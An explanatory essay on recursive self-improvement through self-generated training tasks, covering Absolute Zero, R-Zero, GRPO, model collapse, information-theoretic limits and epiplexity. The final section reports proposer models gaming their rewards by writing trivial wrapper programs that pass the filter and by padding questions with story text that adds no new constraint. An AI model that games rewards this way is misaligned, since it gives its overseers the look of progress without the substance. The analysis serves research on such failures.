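# Whether Self-Generated Training Tasks Keep Expanding or Saturate Under Recursive Self-Improvement

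## How a model generates its own training tasks

A language model learns first from text that people wrote, then from exercises, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. People used to write most of these exercises, but since 2025 several research groups have had the model write them. The model proposes a task and attempts it, a check grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, classifies this as self-play, which means training on tasks or opponents that the model itself generates. The survey calls a run "zero-data" when it starts with only a base model, one that has so far only learned to predict text.

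### One round, step by step

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built such a loop around the programming language Python, which makes a convenient example because an ordinary interpreter can do all the checking. A single model plays two roles, the proposer, which writes tasks, and the solver, which attempts them. Here is a small function, adapted from one of their examples:

```python
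def f(numbers):
    table = [2, 3, 1, 0, 4]
    return sum(table[n] for n in numbers)
```

An example program replaces each number in a list with an entry from a table and adds up the results, so the input [1, 2, 3] gives 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. The program, input and output form a triple, and hiding one of the three produces a task.

If the output is missing, the solver has to trace the program and predict 4, which Zhao and colleagues call deduction. If the input is missing (abduction), the solver sees the program and the output 4 and must find a list that produces it. The original [1, 2, 3] works, as do [4] and [0, 0]. The interpreter runs the function on the solver's list and accepts the answer if the result is 4.

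In an induction task, the solver has to write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The proposer takes an existing program, invents ten inputs for it and writes a short message describing the problem, and the interpreter computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and five of the input-output pairs, but its program must also get the other five right, so memorising the visible pairs does not help. In the published example, the five visible pairs are just enough once the solver guesses that the rule is "replace, then add", because they give five equations for the five unknown table entries.

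Each round begins with the proposer receiving a prompt that contains six earlier triples from a store of past tasks and an instruction to propose something different. The store initially held only the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and the base model wrote a first batch of tasks from there before any training.

Each proposal then goes through a gate, a filter that determines whether it enters the training pool. The gate in Absolute Zero is lenient. The program must run without error and return something, avoid a list of forbidden modules (those for random numbers, clocks, and access to the operating system), and give the same output when the interpreter runs it twice. Every proposal that passes enters the pool, even if the proposer earns no reward for it.

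The solver then attempts the task eight times, and the fraction of correct attempts gives an estimate of its solve rate. The interpreter again acts as the verifier and checks each attempt. The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted one. The proposer's reward for a valid task is one minus the solve rate, or zero if the solver gets every attempt right or every attempt wrong. For example, the proposer receives 0.75 for a task solved in two of the eight attempts and 0.125 for one solved in seven.

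One update then adjusts the shared weights for both roles and all three task forms, and the next round starts from the updated model. The tasks and solutions the model produces make up its self-generated training distribution. This distribution shifts from round to round because each update changes how the model writes tasks as well as how it solves them.

### How a reward changes the model

The updates use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model sees only the question and writes its own reasoning and answer, whereas in supervised training it learns to imitate a worked solution word by word. A checker scores the answer but not the reasoning, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This also reinforces muddled reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

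A score means little without something to compare it with. One older method trains a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, set out alongside it, does without the second network. It samples a group of attempts at the same question and compares them with one another. Attempt *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, receives the advantage

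Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and the size and sign of the advantage set how strongly the update favours or discourages that attempt. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and rewards are 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the question contributes no reward signal. Adding more such questions does not change this. Sampling more answers per question can help with some of the questions the solver failed, since a larger group may include a rare success, but it cannot help with a question the solver always answers correctly.

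Absolute Zero uses a variant that compares each reward with the average for the same task form and role, which makes six averages in all. A task the solver always solves therefore still slightly reinforces what the solver already does. Absolute Zero discourages such tasks by giving the proposer zero reward for them.

### A loop without an interpreter

Absolute Zero's answer key is reliable because the interpreter computes it, but mathematics problems in ordinary language come with no such key. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one base model, a Challenger (the proposer) and a Solver, and trains them in turn, freezing one while the other learns. The Solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. The Challenger gets the most reward for questions on which half of the ten answers agree with that answer, and it loses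 reward for near-duplicate questions within a batch.

After its own training, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The gate keeps a question only if between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers match the majority. Very low agreement often means the question is ambiguous or the majority answer is unreliable, so the gate removes some bad questions along with those that are too hard. The Solver then trains on the remaining questions with GRPO, completing one iteration.

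The Solver's training labels come from a majority vote among its own answers. Huang and colleagues checked samples of the filtered questions against answers from GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, which they treated as correct. The majority labels were right for 79% of questions after the first iteration and 63% after the third. The questions had become harder by then, and a majority vote is least reliable on hard questions.

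Both loops raised scores on human-written tests. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score across code and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. The model's mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although all its training tasks were in Python.

### Text, solutions and tasks

Discussions of self-training often conflate three practices with quite different limits. In the simplest, a model generates text that nobody checks, and the next model trains on it. The much-cited finding of model collapse comes from this setting and does not automatically apply to training loops with a verifier.

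A model can also train on its own checked solutions to tasks that somebody else supplied. In STaR, a 2022 method by Zelikman and colleagues, a model writes out reasoning for given questions and trains on the reasoning that ends in the right answer. Liu, Qi and colleagues observe in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) that methods of this family saturate once they have exhausted the initial distribution. Doing without human labels does not remove this limit if the questions stay fixed. *LongZero* (2026), a paper on reasoning over long documents, distinguishes methods that need no human labels from methods that need no human questions. Only methods without fixed questions can adapt the supply of tasks as the solver changes.

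Absolute Zero and R-Zero also generate the questions. Yang and colleagues describe five levels of decreasing human supervision. Models start to generate their own experience at the fourth level, after rewards have stopped depending on human evaluation. At the fifth level, which Yang and colleagues present as an idealised case, the policy, rewards, tasks and environments all change together.

The term "zero data" is slightly overstated. The loop needs no ready-made collection of training problems, but the base model had already trained on human writing, and people chose Python, the three task forms and the wording of the prompts.

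### Expansion, recycling, saturation and collapse

A loop can produce valid tasks for a long time without improving the solver, so it helps to define a unit of progress, the *new computation*. This is a reusable procedure that the solver can carry out within a fixed budget of samples and tokens after training, but could not before. The budget matters because a model with unlimited tries will find many answers by luck.

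*Expansion* is a run of rounds in which accepted tasks keep adding new computations. For example, a solver might handle the table function above but fail all 64 attempts at each program that searches a list for neighbouring numbers with a given sum. The proposer writes a few easy cases, the solver gets some of them right and trains on them, and it can then solve unfamiliar programs of the same kind. Some rounds later, the tasks use that search inside a two-dimensional grid, which the solver could not do before, and it learns to solve those too.

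In *recycling*, tasks look new but require only computations the solver already has. For example, a new task might change the table to [5, 0, 2, 2, 9], rename the function, or replace the numbers with letters. A program that compared the wording would count all of these as new tasks, even though the solver still looks up entries and adds them.

*Saturation* means that further rounds bring no improvement, though performance need not get worse. For example, a solver might score 60% on an outside test after round five and still score 60% after round fifty. Recycling can cause this, but so can a solver too small to absorb what the tasks contain or a verifier that mislabels the hard tasks, and the cause can't be identified from the test score alone.

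*Collapse* is a loss of ability or variety caused by continued training on self-generated data. For example, the same solver drops from 60% to 50%, or a proposer that used to write fifty kinds of program now writes only variations on the identity function.

### From PowerPlay to R-Zero

Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in the early 2000s explored a pair of agents, one inventing questions and the other predicting the answers. Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2011) turned this into a curriculum by repeatedly searching for the simplest problem that the solver could not yet solve. In 2017, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced asymmetric self-play, one of a family of methods that invent tasks for an agent, typically without supervision. Absolute Zero rewards the proposer according to the solver's success, a practice closely related to asymmetric self-play.

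AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength in 2017 by learning from games against itself. Self-generated training is easier in board games because the opponent is the task and improves along with the player, and the rules settle who won. Comparable methods for language models came later. In 2022, STaR trained a model on its own checked solutions, and in 2024 Poesia and colleagues' Minimo combined learning to conjecture with learning to prove in formal mathematics. Absolute Zero followed in May 2025 and R-Zero in August.

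### The puzzle

Recursive self-improvement is the old idea that an AI system might improve itself, and that each improvement might make the next easier. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system that has surpassed humans may learn little from tasks they write. Such a system would depend heavily on tasks it generates itself. If its proposer could no longer supply tasks with uncertain outcomes, this kind of training loop would stop improving the system, however much computation remained.

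There is no obvious reason why it should run out. The supply of possible Python programs is endless, and Zhao and colleagues describe a cycle that a model can repeat indefinitely. The published runs look different. Huang and colleagues followed three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, through four iterations of R-Zero, with these average scores in mathematics:

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
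|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 billion | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |

The largest of the three models gained 5.5 points in the first iteration and one more over the next two, then lost about 2.5 in the fourth. Its average over a wider set of tests, which the *R-Zero* project page lists, peaked earlier, at the second iteration. Changes of about a point may be noise (the middle model fell and then partly recovered), but in every row the first iteration brought most of the improvement and the score after the fourth was below the peak.

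The problem appears milder in Absolute Zero. Its 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps on tests resembling its own tasks, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models continued to improve. Liu and colleagues reviewed a wider set of systems and found that most of those combining a proposer, solver and verifier plateaued early, while those with only a proposer and solver improved rapidly and then became unstable.

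All of these runs are small. R-Zero's longest run in the table amounts to 60 solver updates, Absolute Zero's configuration specifies 500 steps, and neither group trained a model above 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues add that outsiders can see only the work that the leading laboratories publish. The levelling off may therefore be specific to small models, short runs and unreliable answer keys, or it may happen in any loop where a model learns only from itself.

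## Whether a closed loop can produce information it did not start with

If a closed loop could never gain information, that alone would explain the early plateaus. The argument that it can't rests on the data processing inequality, an undisputed theorem.

### The data processing inequality

The *mutual information* between two quantities, I(X; Y), is the number of bits of uncertainty about X that disappear when one learns Y. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y. The inequality then states

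I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

For example, X could be last Tuesday's weather in Oslo, Y a newspaper report about it and Z a summary of the report. However good the summary is, it can't contain more information about the weather than the report does.

In a training loop, X is the outside world, Y is the base model and Z is the model after many rounds of self-play. Absolute Zero starts from the base model's weights, a Python interpreter and random numbers, and everything it produces follows from these. If the base model has no information about last Tuesday's weather, the final model has none either.

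A similar limit holds for Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Applying a program f to x gives K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c, where c is a constant. In this sense, a million generated tasks contain hardly more information than the model, the training code and the random seed that produced them.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, by the same reasoning, AlphaZero's trained network should contain almost no information, because the rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short. Yet the network takes up megabytes and plays at a superhuman level. The theorem is correct, so its notion of information must leave out whatever AlphaZero gained by playing.

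### Training a model on its own output

The inequality sets a ceiling, but it doesn't determine what training does below that ceiling. One case has an exact answer. A model Q generates text, and its successor R trains on that text in the ordinary way, by minimising the log-loss −log R(x) averaged over the samples x. For any x,

−log R(x) = −log Q(x) + log(Q(x)/R(x)).

Averaging over samples from Q turns the first term into H(Q), the entropy of Q. The second becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far R differs from Q:

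expected loss of R = H(Q) + KL(Q‖R).

The entropy depends only on the old model, so training can reduce only the divergence. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when R = Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the old model.

Suppose the old model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 20% of the time. On the old model's answers, a copy of it has an expected loss of 0.72 bits, while a successor that is right 80% of the time has an expected loss of 1.92 bits. Training on those answers would pull the successor back towards 20%, because the objective doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

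This derivation is central to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026). The press treated an earlier version as proof that self-improvement must fail. Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* (2026), for instance, called self-training a "fool's errand".

The current text drops the requirement that outside data make up some minimum share of every generation's training, and it describes its thesis as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. It still claims that a model does not improve merely by matching its own output distribution.

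Zenil and colleagues explicitly exempt self-play from this claim. A chess program may generate all its own games, but the rules determine who wins. Similarly, a proof checker rejects an invalid proof regardless of the model's confidence in it. By this standard, Absolute Zero is not a closed loop, because the interpreter checks answers independently of the model. R-Zero is closer to a closed loop, because copies of a single base model supply the questions, the answers and the majority vote. In such a system, scores can rise because the copies agree more often, even if they haven't become more competent.

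They also raise a harder problem for recursive self-improvement. A chess score defines a bounded task, but open-ended improvement would probably require the evaluator to improve as well. The more of the evaluation a system generates for itself, the less there is to stop it from optimising a flawed measure. As a solution, they propose "symbolic model synthesis", which means constructing explicit programs, equations or other mechanisms and testing their consequences. A neural network that does this would meet their proposal, so the argument is much less of a case against language models than the headlines suggested.

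### Model collapse

A real successor differs from its predecessor, partly because it trains on a finite sample. An event with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand items. If the event is absent, a successor that reproduces the frequencies in its sample gives it probability zero, and no later generation can recover it.

Zenil and colleagues calculate the average loss of diversity under this simple kind of resampling, measuring diversity as the probability that two random draws differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in a sample of N items from the previous one, it keeps on average a fraction 1 − 1/N of the diversity. With 100 samples per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 69 generations.

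In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe two stages of model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses the rare events in the original data. In the late stage, its output bears little resemblance to that data and often varies much less. They identify three sources of error: finite samples, models that can't represent the true distribution, and learning procedures that don't find the best fit. They also prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation's curve, the variance shrinks to zero with probability one.

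In one experiment, researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of articles. They had it write continuations of those articles, trained the next model on the continuations, and so on. Perplexity on the original text rose over the generations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a passage about translations into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

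OPT-125m is tiny by current standards, and papers on larger models had reported that self-training helps. To find out why the results differed, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, used two versions of OLMo-2, an open model whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens (word fragments) and then trained on them. When it wrote without a prompt, the average score over six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to 58.6 for the 7-billion-parameter version and from 65.3 to 63.6 for the 13-billion-parameter version. Prompting it with the first few words of a real document made little difference.

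The generated text seems to have been at fault, since a billion tokens of real text under the same settings raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger one's unchanged. Filtering the generated text by perplexity didn't raise the average above the base model's either. This fits the derivation above, because the filter ranked text by the model's own probabilities and used no independent information about quality.

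The decline was slow, at one to two points over three rounds. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-training probably owes its gains to outside intelligence that people have built into the pipelines. Their experiment shows well enough that unchecked self-training fails at this scale, but they didn't test such a pipeline, so their explanation for the successes is still a conjecture.

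### Keeping or adding real data

In these experiments, new text mostly replaced old text. The outcome changes if outside data keep arriving. Zenil and colleagues describe each new model as a mixture of an outside distribution P, with weight α, and the previous model, with weight 1 − α. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. If the outside share falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error still goes to zero. If it falls as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains. Whether the error disappears depends on the total correction over all rounds, so the outside share in any one round can become arbitrarily small. Sample sizes must also grow fast enough for the correction to outweigh the sampling noise.

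Keeping old data can also prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) studies models that train on all the real and synthetic data accumulated so far. Under standard statistical assumptions, these models avoid collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero, if the samples are large enough. The required sample size grows only slowly with the number of rounds. Without those assumptions, collapse can happen arbitrarily quickly, though the examples that prove this are artificial.

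*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes biased coins and the Poisson distribution. Suppose a model estimates a coin's bias from a sample, generates a new sample with that bias and estimates again. The expected share of heads stays the same from one round to the next, but the actual share fluctuates until it reaches 0% or 100%. It then stays there, because the model produces only one outcome. If the share starts at 60% heads, it ends at all heads with probability 60% and at all tails with probability 40%.

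Adding one outside data point in every round can prevent this, even when the number of self-generated points is arbitrarily large. The model's parameters θ then settle into a stable distribution proportional to

exp(−2m · KL(q‖θ)),

where q is the outside source and m is the number of outside points per round. The number of self-generated points doesn't appear in the formula, so they can't swamp the outside one. But the formula also implies that with m = 1 the parameters continue to vary widely around the values that fit q. One point per round stops the collapse, and an accurate model still needs more.

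*Physical Review Letters* later published the study. Infobae's *Investigadores trabajan para evitar el acúmulo de alucinaciones de la IA* (2026) reported that a single outside data point prevented collapse in all cases, and that the group saw a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network. The preprint's claim is narrower, because the effect depends on the model and the outside source. Gulf News' *As AI learns from AI, experts warn of model collapse* adds that the researchers have not yet established whether the principle holds for large language models.

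Outside data helps less if the learner can't tell it apart from its own output. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies this as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language from a known collection and reveals valid sentences one at a time. The learner must eventually produce only valid sentences that it hasn't yet seen. In the replay version, the adversary may also show the learner its own earlier outputs, including invalid ones.

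Whether replay does harm depends on how success is defined. If the learner must succeed after the same fixed number of examples for every language, replay makes no difference. If the required number may vary with the language, replay can make an otherwise solvable task impossible, even when the set of languages is countable. If the learner has to name a whole language rather than produce sentences, replay can make success impossible even when there are only finitely many languages to choose from.

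A learner can guard against its own outputs by ignoring any example that matches one, but if it has already guessed many valid sentences, it then discards real evidence when they turn up. The successful algorithm for the first case avoids this by restricting the learner's early outputs. Racca and colleagues compare such methods to data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering. The game fits text from the web better than it fits a self-play loop, because the loop can keep a record of what it wrote.

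All these remedies stop a model from getting worse. They pull it towards an existing outside distribution, so they don't explain how a loop could make a model better than its data.

### What a verifier adds

Suppose now that a verifier checks every sample and the successor trains only on the correct ones. Zenil and colleagues treat any such selection as a reweighting of the model's distribution P:

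P_w(x) = w(x)P(x)/Z.

Here w(x) is 1 for an accepted sample and 0 for a rejected one, and Z is the share that the verifier accepts. The self-imitation derivation still applies, but the best successor is now a copy of P_w instead of P. If 20% of the samples are correct, each correct answer becomes five times as likely, and the distribution shifts by

KL(P_w‖P) = log₂(1/Z) = log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits

per accepted item. In the yes-or-no example, the ideal successor is right every time, assuming the verifier makes no mistakes.

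The shift per accepted item is larger for harder tasks, but so is the number of attempts needed to find one:

| Share of samples correct | Shift per accepted item (bits) | Attempts per accepted item | Shift divided by attempts (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 2.32 | 5 | 0.46 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 100 | 0.07 |

The last column peaks at 0.53 bits when about 37% of samples are correct, which is one reason to prefer tasks of intermediate difficulty.

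The number of bits measures how far the distribution moves, not whether the move is useful. A filter that kept only answers containing a semicolon would also shift the distribution by 2.32 bits if 20% of the answers contained one. Reweighting also can't produce an answer that the model gave zero probability, and an answer that would turn up once in a trillion attempts is too rare to find in practice.

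When a verifier brings in new facts, as a laboratory experiment can, the data processing inequality doesn't apply to the model alone. A Python interpreter brings in no facts about the world, so the inequality still applies. Someone with unlimited time could work out every one of its verdicts from the program and the proposed answer. The interpreter saves the model from doing that computation, which is valuable only because the model's own computation is limited.

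### Information for a limited observer

Zenil and colleagues give a simple illustration of what a limit on computation changes. A list of n entries contains a single 1, and the rest are zeros. The whole list determines the position of the 1, which amounts to log₂ n bits. A reader who can check only b of the entries obtains, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b) bits.

Checking half of a list of 1,024 entries yields, on average, 5.5 of the 10 bits, and checking more yields more, although the list never changes. Further computation can give a learner access to information already in its data.

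Finzi and colleagues develop this idea into a theory of what a limited observer can learn. They begin with the *minimum description length* principle, which chooses the model H that allows the shortest total description of the data x:

L(x) = min over H of [L(H) − log₂ P(x | H)].

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and the second is the number needed to write down the data with the model's help. For 10,000 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, a fair-coin model is very short but leaves 10,000 bits of data to record. Specifying the 90% might add 20 bits to the model, but it reduces the data to about 4,690 bits. A model that lists every flip leaves nothing to record but is about 10,000 bits long. The 90% model has the smallest total, about 4,710 bits, because it describes the coin's bias but not the individual flips.

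The next step is to admit only programs that finish within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that minimises the total description length of a data set X under this limit. Its two parts then have separate names:

- *Epiplexity*, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the length of the program. It measures the structure that the observer can extract.
- *Time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the expected number of bits that remain. It measures what looks random to that observer.

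The coin flips have tiny epiplexity and about 4,690 bits of time-bounded entropy. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. In practice, researchers estimate both by training neural networks on the data.

Deterministic computation can create information for an observer with limited time. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, as cryptographers believe, one could stretch a 100-bit seed into a million bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. The output contains 100 bits of information for an observer with unlimited time, but nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy for a fast one. The fast observer can still learn almost nothing from it, because its epiplexity, the amount of learnable structure, stays close to a small constant.

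The direction of a computation can also matter. A *one-way permutation* f maps n-bit strings one-to-one onto n-bit strings, and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Let X be a random n-bit string and Y = f(X). In Shannon's theory, describing X and Y takes n bits in either order. An observer with limited computing time who sees X first can compute Y, so describing Y takes almost no extra bits. If the observer sees Y first, it can't work out X, even though Y completely determines X. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way permutations exist, the total time-bounded entropy is higher when Y comes first, by an amount that grows faster than log n.

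A proposer can use this asymmetry by working in the easy direction and setting the task in the hard one. It can multiply two primes and set the product as a factoring problem, or run a program and hide the input, as in Absolute Zero's abduction tasks. Either way, it has a valid answer to a problem it might be unable to solve. A perfectly one-way function would still make a poor training task, because no amount of practice would let a solver reverse it quickly. Useful tasks are hard to reverse but have a method the solver can learn.

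### How computation creates structure

Cellular automata show how much depends on the choice of computation. These are rows of cells, each on or off, that update according to a simple rule about each cell and its two neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 updates, using three rules of almost identical length:

- Rule 15 produces a repeating pattern. The models learned it quickly, and it contained little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy.
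- Rule 30 produces output that is intractable to predict with limited computation. The models made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero.
- Rule 54 produces complex but partly predictable patterns. The models kept improving as they received more computation, and epiplexity was high.

All three rules can supply unlimited valid tasks, and an interpreter could check every answer. Only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

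A learner may need a longer program than the one that generated its data. In another experiment, a program picked random probabilities for moving between eight symbols and used them to write a sequence. The model was given only some of these probabilities. To predict the sequence well, it had to use the ones it was given and infer the others from the symbols so far. The model learned to do both, although the generating program contained no inference step. Epiplexity was higher when some of the probabilities were hidden than when all or none were.

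This is a plausible answer to the AlphaZero puzzle. The rules of chess are short, but a player who can't search every possible game needs a large store of strategy to play well. The mathematical guarantees are much weaker than the experimental results. Finzi and colleagues prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which is a very slow rate. They think there is probably no general limit on how far a learner's program can exceed the one that generated its data, but they have not proved it.

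The amount of structure also depends on the observer. With limited computation, the models for rule 54 had to learn about moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain level of computation, a model that could write out the intermediate steps did better by applying the rule repeatedly. That takes only a short program, so the measured epiplexity suddenly fell. Finzi and colleagues regard this as unusual and expect more computation to reveal more structure in most natural data. But it means a source of tasks can become less instructive as a solver grows stronger.

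A training loop also needs structure that its current solver lacks. Conditional epiplexity, S_T(X | m), measures this as the length of the best program for X when the program has access to an existing model m. By this measure, recycled tasks might add a good deal to a fresh network but almost nothing to the current solver.

### Structure and usefulness

High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the position-first format had higher epiplexity. After further training on two new tasks, the models trained on that format were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but about equal to the others on puzzles that asked for the best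 next move.

Epiplexity measures how much structure a model acquires, whatever that structure is about. If a loop generated ever more complex cellular automata, its solver might keep learning about new patterns and collisions without scoring higher on a fixed set of mathematics problems.

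## How the task proposer is rewarded, and how its tasks degenerate

The tasks a loop produces depend mainly on how it rewards the proposer. Ideally, the reward for each task would measure how much the solver will learn from it. Zhao and colleagues define the reward in principle as the improvement they expect from training on the task, but nobody knows that number in advance. Absolute Zero and R-Zero use the solve rate instead, because the loop can estimate it from a few attempts.

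### Rewards based on the solve rate

Absolute Zero's reward of 1 − s, where s is the share of eight attempts that succeed, appears to favour tasks that are barely solvable, since one success in eight earns 0.875. But with a task that hard, all eight attempts often fail and the proposer earns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

which reaches its maximum of about 0.65 at p = 26%. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

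R-Zero's reward peaks at 50%. Huang and colleagues define it as

max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − |C|/B),

where p is the share of the Solver's ten answers that match the most common one. Leaving the last term aside, a question earns 1 if five answers match, 0.6 if seven do and 0.2 if nine do. The last term is the repetition penalty. It groups the B questions in a batch by BLEU score, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share, and subtracts the fraction of the batch that falls in the question's own group C. If a fifth of the batch consists of variations on one question, each variation loses 0.2.

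Unlike s, this p measures agreement among the Solver's answers, not their correctness. If the Solver gives the same wrong answer five times and five other answers once each, the question still gets the full difficulty reward.

### Why medium difficulty helps

Suppose the solver receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it is right with probability p, its reward has variance p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. To see why the variance matters, let π(y) be the probability that the solver writes attempt y, and r the reward for that attempt. The direction in which the weights should move to raise p is

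∇p = E[(r − p) ∇log π(y)],

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

‖∇p‖ ≤ √(p(1 − p)) · √(E‖∇log π(y)‖²).

The first factor shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so a small update can hardly change the success rate on a question the solver almost always or almost never gets right. The second factor describes how sensitive the solver's output is to its weights.

Sampling makes this worse. GRPO gets no reward signal from a group of attempts with identical rewards, and with eight attempts the probability of such a group is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸:

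| Solve rate p | Reward variance p(1 − p) | Chance that all eight attempts agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 25% | 0.19 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 43% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 92% |

As a solver improves from 50% to 99% on a fixed set of questions, the share of wasted groups rises from almost none to about 12 in 13. *LILO* (Foster, Sims et al., 2025) shows that most existing methods cannot learn from questions the solver always or never gets right. As a result, people spend much effort producing new datasets of suitable difficulty for the latest models.

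Some systems discard tasks that the solver gets right on every attempt or on none. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the solver turns short stories into optimisation problems and working code, and a filter keeps a story if between one and seven of eight attempts succeed.

Measuring solve rates can be slow. Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* that a single attempt at a software-engineering task may take tens of minutes. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether the solver would succeed on one to three of eight attempts. When they rewarded the proposer with the probe's prediction, the share of coding tasks in that range rose from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

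The proposer also drifted towards a single topic when the probe stayed fixed. Taking the lowest score from several probes reduced the drift, and the share of tasks in the target range remained 86% above its starting level.

### Tasks of equal difficulty can differ in value

The variance argument shows that tasks at the extremes teach little, but tasks in the middle can also teach little. Suppose a program runs a long pseudorandom calculation and returns the last bit. A solver that guesses will be right half the time, which gives the highest possible variance and earns Absolute Zero's proposer a reward of about 0.5. But the solver can't learn to do better, and training only reinforces whatever reasoning happened to precede the lucky guesses.

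Less extreme cases are probably more common. A solver might fail half of its table look-ups on very long lists because it makes a mistake partway through, and half of its searches for neighbouring numbers because it is only starting to learn the method. The solve rates are equal, but the solver learns a new computation only from the search tasks.

Rewarding difficulty has helped only modestly in experiments. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer without a reward, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Showing the proposer earlier tasks as examples mattered more, since the average fell to 43.8 without them. In a similar comparison on a coding model in *CompassPlay* (2026), the difficulty reward raised the coding average from 55.0 to 56.9 but left the mathematics average about the same (48.0 without it and 47.7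 with it). The version without the reward ran only once, so the small difference in mathematics means little.

R-Zero gained more from training its Challenger. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.0 in mathematics with questions from an untrained Challenger and 49.9 with questions from a trained one. The 8-billion-parameter model gained only 1.6 points. But the Challenger's training also included the repetition penalty, and removing that penalty alone lowered the smaller model's score by 3.3 points, so the difficulty term probably explains only part of the gain.

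### Trivial and padded tasks

Reinforcement learning favours whatever earns the reward, including shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues found one when they tried to make tasks harder over successive rounds. In half of the prompts, they asked the proposer to write a program f that used one to three earlier programs. The model often wrote an f that returned the output of the earlier program g unchanged, so that f(g(x)) = g(x). These tasks used the required program and passed the filter, but they were no harder than before. Zhao and colleagues suggest penalising programs whose output equals g(x), though a proposer could avoid that penalty by adding 1 to the output.

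Tasks can also become longer without becoming more instructive. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, observe that questions in unguided self-play may get longer while the solver stops improving. In their example, the proposer follows a failed question with one that has more story text but no new mathematical constraint. Rewarding complexity directly doesn't seem to solve this. Zhao and colleagues tried two standard measures of code complexity as additional rewards and did not find them particularly helpful. Code that has no effect on a program's output can still raise its score on such measures.

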